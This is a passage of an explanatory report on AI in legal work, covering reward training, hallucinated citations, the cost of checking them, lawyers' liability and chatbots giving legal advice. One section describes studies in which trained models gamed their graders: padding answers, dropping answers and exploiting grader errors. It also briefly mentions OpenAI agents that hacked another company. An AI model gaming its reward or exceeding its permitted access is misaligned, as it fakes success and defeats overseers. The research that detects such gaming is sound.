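Tenet's results are similar. It fully passed almost twice as many of Harvey's unseen tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of nine percentage points. Harvey also reports large gains on two outside tests that it hadn't used in training, one on corporate law assignments and one on contract negotiation, so the model seems to have learned more than how to satisfy one company's rubrics. The size of the gain on the corporate law test is uncertain, though, because Harvey's software alone raised the untrained model's score from 58.8% to 67.5%. A comparison with the untrained model's published score therefore overstates the effect of training.

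Tenet improved least on difficult reasoning. PRBench, a test from the AI data company Scale AI, covers professional reasoning in law and finance. On its 250 hardest questions, the share of criteria met rose from 36.0% to 36.8% after training, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Higher grades without better work

A model can also raise its reward without improving its work. Sahoo and Shenk showed this by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a deliberately crude reward that favoured case citations, legal jargon and length, but not correct answers. On 320 yes-or-no legal questions, the model's accuracy fell from 50%, the same as guessing, to 7.2%.

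The model had mostly stopped giving an answer. The share of its responses that included one in the required form fell from 90% to 11%. Longer responses received more reward, so they grew until they reached a length limit, which could cut off the answer at the end. Sahoo and Shenk don't yet know whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. The experiment shows how such a failure can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how common the failure is, because no serious developer would use this reward.

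More careful rewards can still depend partly on style. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used three kinds of reward for answers about Chinese law. One measures how closely the writing resembles real judicial documents, such as in sentence length and the frequency of conjunctions. The others grade the legal content and the reasoning. Training improved scores on all three. A model trained on the style reward alone could learn to write like a judge and still get the law wrong.

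Detailed rubrics reduce the problem but don't remove it. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric, and had three stronger AI models check the grades. When a weak grader scored the medical answers, all three checkers rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria at first and 65% by the end of training. For example, the grader accepted half of a two-part requirement, or a point that the answer only implied. With a better grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

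In a similar check, Harvey's grader for the GLM-5.1 project matched the consensus of two stronger models on more than 97% of criteria. But by Harvey's account, this check came before the training. Mahmoud and colleagues' results are a reason to repeat it afterwards, because a model can learn to exploit its grader's errors.

Even accurate grading doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. After the medical training with the better grader, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

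Mahmoud and colleagues think the balance of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only about 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. Their evidence is a correlation, and AI models, not doctors, made the comparisons.

This imbalance would matter a good deal for Novak's handbook claim. Harvey describes its rubrics as listing the substantive points that good work must contain. A brief that defends the claim can earn credit for each argument it makes, while one that drops the claim earns credit for doing so only if whoever wrote the rubric foresaw that choice. Training on such rubrics could teach a model to include everything, whereas Novak's lawyer showed judgement by leaving something out. Harvey's training slightly favours shorter documents, which should help, but Harvey reports no comparison in which lawyers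 choose, without a rubric, between Tenet's work and the untrained model's.

Developers have several ways to limit the problem. *MetaRubric* (2026) adds explicit checks that the required information is in the answer, and improved results on medical tasks. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers graded the model's work every 20 training steps with both the training grader and a stronger, unrelated one. A growing gap between the two scores suggests that the model is exploiting its grader. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that an auditing agent caught all six training runs in which a model had exploited its grader. But it also describes a model whose creative writing fooled even the stronger grader, and it concludes that a better grader doesn't fix a badly specified rubric.

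### What evidence of judgement would look like

A good test would be to give a model Novak's whole file as it stood on the day the motion arrived and ask what to do next, without mentioning the handbook claim. The model would have to identify that there was a decision to make, which is the part of professional work that Schön emphasised.

Researchers could then change one fact at a time. If the judge had recently criticised another lawyer for padding a brief, there would be more reason to drop the claim. If the copy of the handbook that Novak received had no disclaimer, her lawyer should probably defend the claim. If the plant made bottles instead of packaging, the advice should stay the same. A model that always recommended dropping the claim would get many of these versions right without any judgement.

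Experienced lawyers could grade the model's advice blind against a colleague's, using knowledge they can't put into words. Forecasts would add a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The model and the lawyers would each estimate the probability that a claim would survive, and researchers would compare those estimates with judges' later rulings. Of the claims that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance, about one in ten should survive.

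Current tests measure parts of professional judgement. Harvey's rubrics cover recommendations, but the right answers were settled in advance. *DLawBench* measures whether a model asks a client the necessary questions. In Salinas and colleagues' study, law professors judged answers to open-ended hypotheticals, but other professors had already framed the questions. The "decision" category in Huang and colleagues' benchmark is mostly predicting sentences and court judgments. Drozdov and colleagues' research test leaves out strategy. Researchers have tested whether AI can choose between research proposals, but none of these legal tests requires a model to decide which claims to give up and then checks whether the decision was sound.

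Models may therefore already have more legal judgement than anyone has measured, or much less than their writing suggests. Researchers could start by testing how well models forecast rulings on motions to dismiss, because US federal courts publish these rulings, and any issued after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data.

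## Invented citations and the cost of checking AI work

The cases a brief cites have to exist and support its points, however good the judgement behind it. Language models sometimes cite a case that no court decided, or cite a real case for a point it doesn't support. Both errors are hallucinations, meaning statements or citations that an AI system presents as fact but that its sources don't support. A lawyer who drafts with AI has to check for them, which uses up some of the time AI saved.

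### How a model invents a case

A language model writes text a small piece at a time, choosing a likely continuation of what is already there. American case citations follow a fixed pattern, which makes them easy to imitate. In "276 F.3d 659 (5th Cir. 2001)", 276 and 659 are the volume and page in a series of law reports, and the brackets give the court and year. A model trained on many citations can produce another in the right form whether or not the case exists.

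Models usually get famous cases right because those cases appear so often in the training data. For an obscure case, the training data may contain little or nothing, and the model makes up realistic details. Suppose Novak's lawyer asks a chatbot for a decision from her state holding that a voicemail to a safety agency counts as a report. If no such decision exists, the chatbot should say so. But answers to requests like this normally contain a citation, so the model may invent one with a believable year and names.

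For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model the same 92 requests for legal documents, then looked up more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-3.5 models invented around 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o model of mid-2024 invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from November 2025, invented 6.57%. If a brief has 16 citations and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one invented citation is about 18% at the GPT-4o rate and 66% at the GPT-5.1 rate.

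The newer models also cited more cases per document, and those cases were less well known, so they take longer to check. Liu and colleagues concluded that the rate of invented citations was no longer falling consistently. Their data stop at GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, so they can't show whether that is still true.

### What searching a database fixes

Most AI products for lawyers search a legal database for documents that seem relevant to a user's question, then give the model both the documents and the question. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes invented cases much less likely because the model can work from the text of real decisions.

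In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) explain why errors remain. Sometimes no document answers the question. The search may also find a decision that uses the right words but comes from the wrong state or has been overruled. Even with the right decision, the model has to work out what the court held, and judges write for lawyers who already know the background. A decision in Novak's state might describe a worker's argument that a phone call counts as a report and then reject it. A draft that cited this decision as accepting the argument would be wrong, even though the case is real and the draft might quote it accurately.

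Magesh and colleagues tested three research tools, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two from Thomson Reuters, and compared them with GPT-4. They wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered their plan before collecting results, and checked the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it.

The three tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate, with 65% of its answers correct. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research got 42% right and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two tools. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied an abortion-law test that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022.

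These results contradicted the sellers' claims. The preprint, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), quotes LexisNexis promising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". But the researchers designed their questions partly to expose weaknesses, so the rates may be higher than in everyday use. The tools they tested are also out of date, since the preprint appeared in May 2024. Yet in June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still stated in the present tense that such systems hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%.

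Newer counts come from Artificial Analysis, whose version of Harvey's benchmark gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Among the 15 entries on its late 2026 leaderboard, OpenAI's best models had the fewest material hallucinations, about 0.03 per task, or one in every 33 tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the most, at 1.68 per task, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 0.75 per task at its highest setting.

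Muse Spark 1.3 also met 96.0% of the rubric criteria, the highest share on the list, so a firm choosing software by that score would have picked the model that made the most misleading statements. A long document that covers everything can satisfy a rubric and still contain several false claims.

The two studies measure different things, so they don't form a trend. Magesh and colleagues counted answers to short research questions, while Artificial Analysis compares long documents with the files the agent received and doesn't check them against case law. A model that reports a client's contracts accurately could still misread a court decision. But three material errors in 100 long assignments is a low rate, which weakens any claim that language models can't avoid frequent hallucinations.

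### From Mata v. Avianca to 2026

The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in 2023. Two New York lawyers filed a brief full of decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and stood by them after the other side said it couldn't find them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Judge P. Kevin Castel as writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty.

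Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Hicks reports that most involve people representing themselves and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries on 12 October.

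| US entries in Charlotin's database, 12 October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| Self-represented litigants | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, by year: 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026 so far | 4, 14, 207, 361 |

(One entry is in both groups, and about 20 are in neither.)

In February the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". The worldwide count has since fallen from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools. He told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

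The latest counts will probably rise as older decisions are added. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November, more than the 117 recorded for the whole fourth quarter, so some of the additions must be from earlier quarters. The kind of error is also changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's remark that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or statements of law. These are harder to notice than an invented case, so part of the fall may be due to fewer errors being caught rather than fewer being filed.

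The figures also don't give an error rate. Charlotin says the database doesn't track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs were accurate, or how many contained errors that no one reported.

A Delaware case from 2026 shows how the subtler error reaches a court. Lori Will, a judge of the state's Court of Chancery, set out the facts in an order of 1 July, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026). On 22 January, Richard Rollo of the Wilmington law firm Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief that he had revised with AI. Five days later, the other side pointed out invented citations, false quotations and statements of law that the cited decisions didn't support.

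The next day, Rollo filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks from the false quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. For example, it still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the idea that people who manage others' interests usually share their financial stakes. That idea doesn't appear in *Perconti*, which is about someone using company money for personal benefit. A lookup tool would have confirmed that the case exists, but Rollo needed to read it to find the error.

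According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees in AI ethics. He had assigned the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal and hadn't verified the result himself. His clients won the dispute, but the court ordered him to pay $2,500. It didn't penalise the firm.

### How well people check fluent text

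Large firms with review procedures still miss errors. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, wrote to a New York bankruptcy judge to apologise for AI hallucinations in a court filing. The firm admitted that its standard review had missed them (Bar and Bench, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*). The opposing law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them, and Carrier Management (2026) quotes the letter thanking it.

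Having more lawyers sign a filing doesn't guarantee more checking either. In February 2026 the US District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers for one company had broken court rules by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authorities.

Psychologists call people's tendency to accept a machine's output too readily automation bias. Good writing probably makes this worse. A junior lawyer who hasn't understood a case often writes about it vaguely or clumsily, which shows the partner what to check. AI writes just as smoothly when it gets a case wrong. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that a misused case can pass both a database check and a quick skim, because it often concerns a related area of law.

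Better models could make reviewers less careful. A reviewer who finds an error in every fourth citation will keep looking, but a reviewer who has checked 80 citations without finding one may stop opening the cases.

The law students in the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues knew they were using AI, yet the work they did with o1-preview still contained 11 hallucinations. That was an early model, though, and the students may have taken a research exercise less seriously than a court filing.

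Lawyers also make citation errors without AI. Liu and colleagues' citation checker found more than ten errors in appeal briefs that lawyers had filed between 2012 and 2021, including a volume number given as 216 instead of 276. A fair comparison would therefore count the errors that remain after review in both AI drafts and lawyers' own drafts. Court records don't allow this comparison because they contain only the failures. Researchers would have to plant errors in both kinds of draft and count how many of them practising lawyers find.

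### What checking does to the saving

The time a lawyer spends checking an AI draft reduces the savings from using it. Suppose a lawyer who charges $400 an hour takes ten hours to write a brief, which costs $4,000. With AI, drafting takes half an hour and checking takes four hours, so the brief costs $1,800. That saves $2,200 if the brief is equally reliable.

Now suppose that, even after checking, the AI route raises the chance of a serious error by two percentage points. The expected loss is 2% of whatever such an error costs. It cancels the saving when

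0.02 × cost of the error = $2,200,

which gives a cost of $110,000. If an error would cost more than that, the lawyer should write the brief by hand or check for longer.

If checking takes *h* hours, the saving is $400 × (9.5 − *h*). Dividing that saving by the added chance of a serious error gives the break-even cost of such an error.

| Hours of checking | Saving | Break-even if risk rises 0.5 points | If it rises 2 points | If it rises 5 points |
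|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,400 | $680,000 | $170,000 | $68,000 |
| 2 | $3,000 | $600,000 | $150,000 | $60,000 |
| 4 | $2,200 | $440,000 | $110,000 | $44,000 |
| 6 | $1,400 | $280,000 | $70,000 | $28,000 |
| 8 | $600 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $12,000 |

Four hours of checking isn't excessive. If the brief cites 16 cases, four hours allows 15 minutes to read the relevant part of each one and compare it with the draft. A lawyer who writes the brief himself does most of this reading as he writes, but one who starts from an AI draft may be reading the cases for the first time.

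The rows and columns also aren't independent, because less checking usually means more errors. Cutting the checking from four hours to one saves another $1,200. If it also raises the risk of a serious error by one percentage point, it pays only when such an error costs less than $120,000.

Court penalties alone rarely reach these amounts. Vaquill AI found a median of $3,000 among US cases involving lawyers in which the database records a sum above $1. A two-percentage-point increase in the chance of paying $3,000 adds $60 in expected cost. The largest sum, $110,204 in an Oregon case, is almost exactly the model's break-even figure. Suspensions are harder to price. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

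The larger risk is usually to the client's case. If Novak's four months' pay comes to $20,000 and a serious error would lose all of it, two extra percentage points of risk cost her $400 on average, much less than the $2,200 saved. She should probably accept the AI draft if the saving goes to her. For a company defending a $50 million claim, the same two points could cost $1 million on average. Taking that risk to save $2,200 would be foolish, so the company's lawyers will check everything.

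Checking therefore limits what AI can save on the most valuable work. In the example, instant drafting would save only another half hour, or $200, because checking takes up nearly all the remaining time. The lawyer now produces briefs about 2.2 times as fast as before, and better AI writing can't raise that above 2.5 times unless checking also gets faster.

When a lawyer files a brief without checking the citations, the opposing lawyers, the judge's clerks and the judge have to check them. The model leaves out their time, so it understates the work that careless use of AI creates. Self-represented litigants can pass this work on without knowing it, since many don't realise that AI invents cases and can't afford the commercial databases.

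### Software that checks citations

The limit matters less as errors get rarer or checking gets faster. If better models reduce the added risk from two points to half a point, the break-even cost rises from $110,000 to $440,000 with no change in checking time. If software also cuts checking to one hour, the break-even cost rises to $680,000 and the lawyer works almost seven times as fast as by hand.

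Checking that a case exists is already quick. The Free Law Project, a US non-profit and Hicks's publisher, offers developers a free tool that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million real ones. The tool can't check whether a case supports the point it's cited for, so Liu and colleagues tested whether AI agents can. They took excerpts from real appeal briefs, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 AI-written descriptions of cases. The agents could search the web and a free database of decisions.

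Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that the best agent, running on GPT-5, found 82.8% of the errors. They also break this figure down by type of error.

| Type of error | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 100% |
| The name and the citation belong to different cases | 97.1% |
| The case doesn't support the point | 84.0% |
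| The quotation isn't exact | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

Free databases often lack the official page numbers, which explains the last result. The agent also ran out of permitted steps in more than a third of the excerpts. Only about 48% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error, so a lawyer would have to check roughly two flags for every real error, but that takes much less time than reading every case.

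If the lawyer still spends four hours checking and this checker then catches 84% of the serious errors he missed, the added risk falls from 2 points to 0.32, and the break-even cost rises to about $690,000. This estimate is optimistic, because errors that get past a careful lawyer are probably also harder for software to find than planted ones. But GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and a newer model with access to a commercial database would probably do better.

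AI can also check briefs that lawyers write without it, which costs little and may catch mistakes they would otherwise file. AI checking might remove more errors than AI drafting introduces. The added risk in the model would then be negative, so there would be no break-even cost and the AI route would be better at any stakes.

Citation checkers don't cover every serious error, though. Hicks describes research by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Citator services, which record what later courts did with each decision, can catch the last of these. In the guide, Hicks leaves the job of finding weak arguments and needless concessions to "a lawyer who knows the client and the case". An AI draft for Novak might concede that a voicemail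 isn't a formal report, then argue with accurate citations that her complaint to her supervisor was enough. A citation checker would find no errors in that draft, even if the concession lost her the case.

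## Who answers for the work: signatures, licences and liability

If that concession lost Novak her case, she could report her lawyer to the state body that disciplines lawyers, and she could sue him for malpractice, which is professional negligence. Nobody can discipline an AI model or collect damages from it. The objection's fifth premise, that courts and clients need a licensed person who answers for the work, rests on this difference.

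### What a signature certifies

Novak's case is now in federal court, where Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies. At least one lawyer must sign every brief, according to Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, a law firm's guide to the rule. By signing, the lawyer certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry and isn't filing the brief for an improper purpose, such as delay. He also certifies that the law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports his legal points, and that his factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after further investigation. Many state courts have similar rules. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02*, for example, requires an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances".

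Under an older version of the federal rule, a signature also certified that the signer had read the document. The committee that revised the rule in 1993 dropped this certification as unnecessary. Its notes, reproduced in Crushendo's *Rule 11*, explain that the other duties "obviously require" reading the document. A lawyer who files an AI draft unread hasn't made the inquiry he certifies, even if every citation is correct.

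The signer may let a junior lawyer or a program do the checking, but he is still responsible for the result. So Rollo paid the penalty in Delaware even though he had assigned the citation checking to others. In federal court, his firm would normally share the responsibility.

People who aren't lawyers can also sign court papers. In 1991 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a client who signs them without a reasonable inquiry violates Rule 11, even if the client has a lawyer. People without lawyers sign for themselves, so if Novak filed a chatbot's brief on her own, she would be certifying it. The fifth premise is therefore too broad. Federal courts require companies to appear through a lawyer, but an individual can use AI instead and answer for the work herself.

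### Professional duties when AI writes the draft

A lawyer also has duties that a person signing her own papers doesn't. He must be competent, keep his client's information confidential and correct false statements he has made to the court. In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is advisory, because each state sets its own rules.

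The committee concluded that lawyers must understand what an AI tool can do and where it fails, but don't have to be AI experts. How much they need to check depends on the tool and the task. Novak's lawyer needs her informed consent before he enters her information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard sentence in his engagement letter isn't enough. If he bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes instructing the tool, he may charge for that time and for reviewing the draft, but not for the hours that AI saved. The committee also concluded that lawyers may not rely on AI alone to advise clients or negotiate for them.

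State bars have since applied the same duties to AI agents. The Alabama State Bar says in *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) that AI creates no new ethical duties and that lawyers remain fully responsible for work done with it. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) reports that Oregon's bar said, with qualifications, that an agent may question prospective clients on its own. The lawyer has to understand how the agent works and protect what clients tell it. An agent could therefore conduct part of Novak's first interview, but her lawyer would be answerable for any important question it failed to ask.

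These duties give clients less protection than the objection suggests. To win a malpractice claim, Novak would have to show that a competent lawyer wouldn't have conceded the point and that she would have done better without the concession. To show the second, she would have to prove much of her original case in the malpractice suit. Most US states don't require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, so she might win and still collect little. If the regulator suspended her lawyer, she would get nothing from the suspension.

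English rules are stricter about insurance, which every solicitors' firm must have. The courts have also been strict about AI. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The client had done the research himself, partly with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it. Dame Victoria Sharp held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, and warned that the worst offenders could face contempt proceedings or a police investigation. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator.

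England has looser rules on who may give legal advice. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, only authorised people may conduct litigation or do a few other kinds of legal work, but anyone may give general legal advice, with exceptions such as immigration. In England, a chatbot that explained Novak's options to her would usually be doing what anyone may do without a licence.

### When a chatbot gives legal advice in the United States

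Most US states forbid the unauthorised practice of law, which means giving legal advice or representation without a licence. Anyone may provide legal information, such as the deadline for a type of claim, but only a lawyer may apply the law to a particular person's situation, for example by telling her that her deadline has passed and which claim to bring instead.

The rules on who can practise law were once much looser. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Kalish (2026) notes that an 1842 New Hampshire law let any citizen over 21 do so. Illinois was stricter, and in 1841 its supreme court rejected a brief because an unlicensed agent had signed it. The court said the licensing law protected clients from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". In the late 1800s companies that did legal work began to compete with lawyers, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing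 legal services.

Nippon's $10.3 million lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in Illinois in March 2026, may show whether such laws apply to chatbots. According to Kalish, the insurer alleges that Graciela Dela Torre, with whom it had already settled, asked ChatGPT whether her lawyer had "gaslit" her when he told her she couldn't reopen the case. ChatGPT said he had, so she fired him, and ChatGPT then wrote more than 60 filings for her. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* quotes Nippon's allegation that ChatGPT "was aware of the settlement agreement" when it helped her.

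OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argues that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person, and so can't practise law, and that Nippon should instead pursue the people who misuse it (Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026)). Nippon replies that a company is responsible for its tools. It also cites OpenAI's account of an incident in which its AI agents, which OpenAI described as "hyperfocused" on a goal, hacked into another company. The case was still pending in October. Nippon relies on the older Illinois law, written for unlicensed individuals, rather than the 1917 ban on corporations practising law, which Kalish considers the more obvious fit. A ruling for OpenAI might therefore leave the 1917 law untested.

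A court could also hold OpenAI liable without deciding whether software can practise law. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the case is about product liability, because the harm came from how OpenAI designed ChatGPT. On that theory, OpenAI would be liable for a defective product, as a carmaker is for faulty brakes.

Legislators have both loosened the rules for software that does licensed work and proposed tightening them. In 1999 a federal court held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for making wills and similar documents, amounted to practising law. The Texas legislature responded by exempting software that carries a disclaimer. In 2025 New York legislators introduced a bill, S7263, that would make chatbot companies liable for answers that only a licensed professional may give, even if users knew they were talking to AI.

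### An audit of 23 chatbots

Until November 2026, estimates of how often chatbots give legal advice were mostly guesswork. That month, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) published *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, which describes a test based on court decisions. They collected 65 cases about people or companies accused of practising law without a licence, in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. For each case they wrote a first-person account of the client's problem and three requests for the kind of help the court had ruled on.

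In one Ohio case, a company charged a couple facing foreclosure $995 and drafted a court document for them. In the test, the user describes the missed mortgage payments, asks which documents to file and then asks for help writing them. An answer counts as legal information if it explains how foreclosure works and what options people generally have, and as advice if it recommends what this couple should file. An answer with even one sentence of advice counts as advice, whether or not it includes a disclaimer.

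The researchers tested 23 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, released between 2023 and 2026. They ran each conversation three times with the user's state included and three times without it, which produced 26,910 answers. Another AI model, Qwen3.8-27B, classified the answers.

- **Advice.** Qwen classified 58.4% of the answers as unauthorised practice, ranging from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models gave advice more often.
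- **Referrals.** The models suggested a lawyer or another source of legal help in 81% of answers, and did so firmly in 61.5%. OpenAI's latest chat model did so in only 38.8%. Newer models made fewer referrals overall, but this trend was weak enough that it could be due to chance.
- **Company policy.** Claude Fable 5's rate was 35.6 percentage points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5's. In January 2026, between the two releases, Anthropic removed a warning about legal advice from its guidelines for Claude. But Haiku is also a smaller model, so the change in policy may not explain the whole difference.

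The 58.4% comes from requests the researchers wrote to draw out advice, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots break the law in ordinary conversations. The average also includes models that few people still use. In a pilot, Qwen matched a legal expert's label on 85% of answers, so many of its labels could be wrong. Courts may also treat a chatbot differently from the people and companies in these cases.

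Four practising lawyers reviewed ten conversations each and found much of the advice incomplete or dangerous. For example, chatbots didn't ask people who had been in car accidents about neurological injuries. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, chatbots told them without finding out whether a delay would help. The interview studies measured the same failures with simulated clients. The reviewers didn't compare the chatbots with human lawyers or with having no help, which is the alternative for many of these users.

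Escher and colleagues want regulators to enforce the existing law. But their results also weaken the objection, because licensing rules evidently haven't kept chatbots from giving legal advice. If Novak asks a chatbot whether to accept a settlement, it will probably tell her, and it is still unresolved who pays if the answer is wrong.

### Whether the other side can read the conversation

Lawyers can also offer confidentiality. Under attorney-client privilege, a court generally can't force a client to reveal private conversations with her lawyer about legal advice. A separate rule, work-product protection, covers material prepared for a lawsuit. If Novak had told her lawyer that she really was late on several mornings, the employer couldn't demand a record of that conversation, but it might be able to get one if she had told a chatbot.

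The leading case is *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). Bradley Heppner, a financier charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to write reports on his possible defence, though his lawyers hadn't asked him to. Federal agents later seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges, and Judge Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read them. He denied privilege for three reasons: Claude isn't a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' conversations, and Heppner hadn't gone to Claude for legal advice, which Claude disclaims giving. The documents didn't become privileged when Heppner later sent them to his lawyers. Even information that came from his lawyers lost its protection once he had typed it into Claude.

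Rakoff left open the possibility that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it could have counted as their agent, like an accountant whom a lawyer brings in to help with a case. Privilege might then cover a client's use of AI, but only because a lawyer was involved.

Other courts have been more protective. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* describes a Michigan case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a woman representing herself kept work-product protection for her AI material. The court reasoned that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so using one isn't disclosure to an opponent. Schwinger (2026), in *In initial rulings, US federal courts split*, suggests that factual differences may explain the two results. Warner had no lawyer whose instructions she could have followed, and hers was a civil case, where the federal civil rules expressly protect material that a party prepares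 for herself.

By mid-April, two more rulings had departed from Rakoff's (Dunn 2026, *2 Discovery Rulings Break With Heppner On AI Privilege Issue*). In June, the Israeli newspaper *Globes* reported that a Texas court had ruled that a ChatGPT consultation in a commercial dispute was privileged (Gil 2026). Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call Rakoff's ruling flawed and argue that it threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide. Until higher courts settle the question, Novak has good reason to tell her lawyer things she wouldn't tell a chatbot.

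### Providers that have permission

Some regulators already allow providers that differ considerably from a traditional law firm. In May 2025 England's Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, which it described as the first law firm to provide its services through AI. The firm helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, with documents ranging from a reminder letter to the papers for a small-claims hearing.

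The regulator approved a limited system. Garfield's AI takes a step only after the client approves it. It doesn't suggest case law, because the regulator considered the risk of invented cases too great. Named solicitors answer for everything the system produces, and the firm carries the usual insurance. Philip Young, a co-founder and former litigator, said at the launch that he was checking every document but planned to check only a sample later.

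Most US states let only lawyers own law firms. Arizona dropped that restriction in 2021 and has since licensed more than 100 businesses with owners who aren't lawyers, each of which must have a lawyer responsible for compliance. Utah went further in 2020 with a trial that let approved companies offer some legal services through software or people without law licences. It later tightened the entry requirements.

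| Arrangement | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|
| Law firm using AI | The lawyer who signs, and usually the firm and any insurer |
| Person using a chatbot without a lawyer | That person, to the court; the AI company's liability is unsettled |
| Garfield.Law | The firm, its named solicitors and its insurer |
| Arizona business with non-lawyer owners | The business and the lawyers who work for it |
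| Company in Utah's scheme | The company, under the conditions of its approval |
| Exempt software in Texas | Possibly the seller, under consumer or product law, but not for unauthorised practice |

None of these regulators has licensed an AI model. At Garfield, the AI does most of the work, and people and a company take responsibility for it.

### What accountability protects

The strong part of the premise is that accountability is an arrangement between people, so a benchmark score can't supply it. A model that passed all of Harvey's tasks would still have no licence to lose and no money to pay Novak. Her lawyer's licence and money were at risk from the day he took her case, however well or badly he would score on those tasks.

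But a company could take on those obligations. On LexBlog, Jay Harrington suggests two signs to watch for: malpractice insurers expressly covering AI-generated legal work, and software companies accepting responsibility for their products' output. For now, he notes, most sellers disclaim warranties and limit damages to the fees the customer has paid.

Benchmark scores do matter here, because the cost of liability depends on how often the AI is wrong. If a provider's AI lost 2% of cases like Novak's through its own errors, the expected loss would be $400 per case, as in the earlier example, before the insurer's costs and profit. At 0.3% it would be $60, which a company could easily add to its price. Insurers would first need reliable error rates from real cases, and nobody has published any.

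Regulators can also change the rules, and critics say they should, because licensing protects lawyers' incomes as well as their clients. Escher and colleagues, who favour enforcement, cite research showing that lawyers file more complaints about unauthorised practice than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few serious injuries from it in a year. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a New York non-profit, Upsolve, that trained volunteers to help people fill in a check-box form responding to debt lawsuits. More than 70% of defendants in such suits lose because they never respond. Upsolve won a court order protecting its volunteers from prosecution, but an appeals court overturned it.

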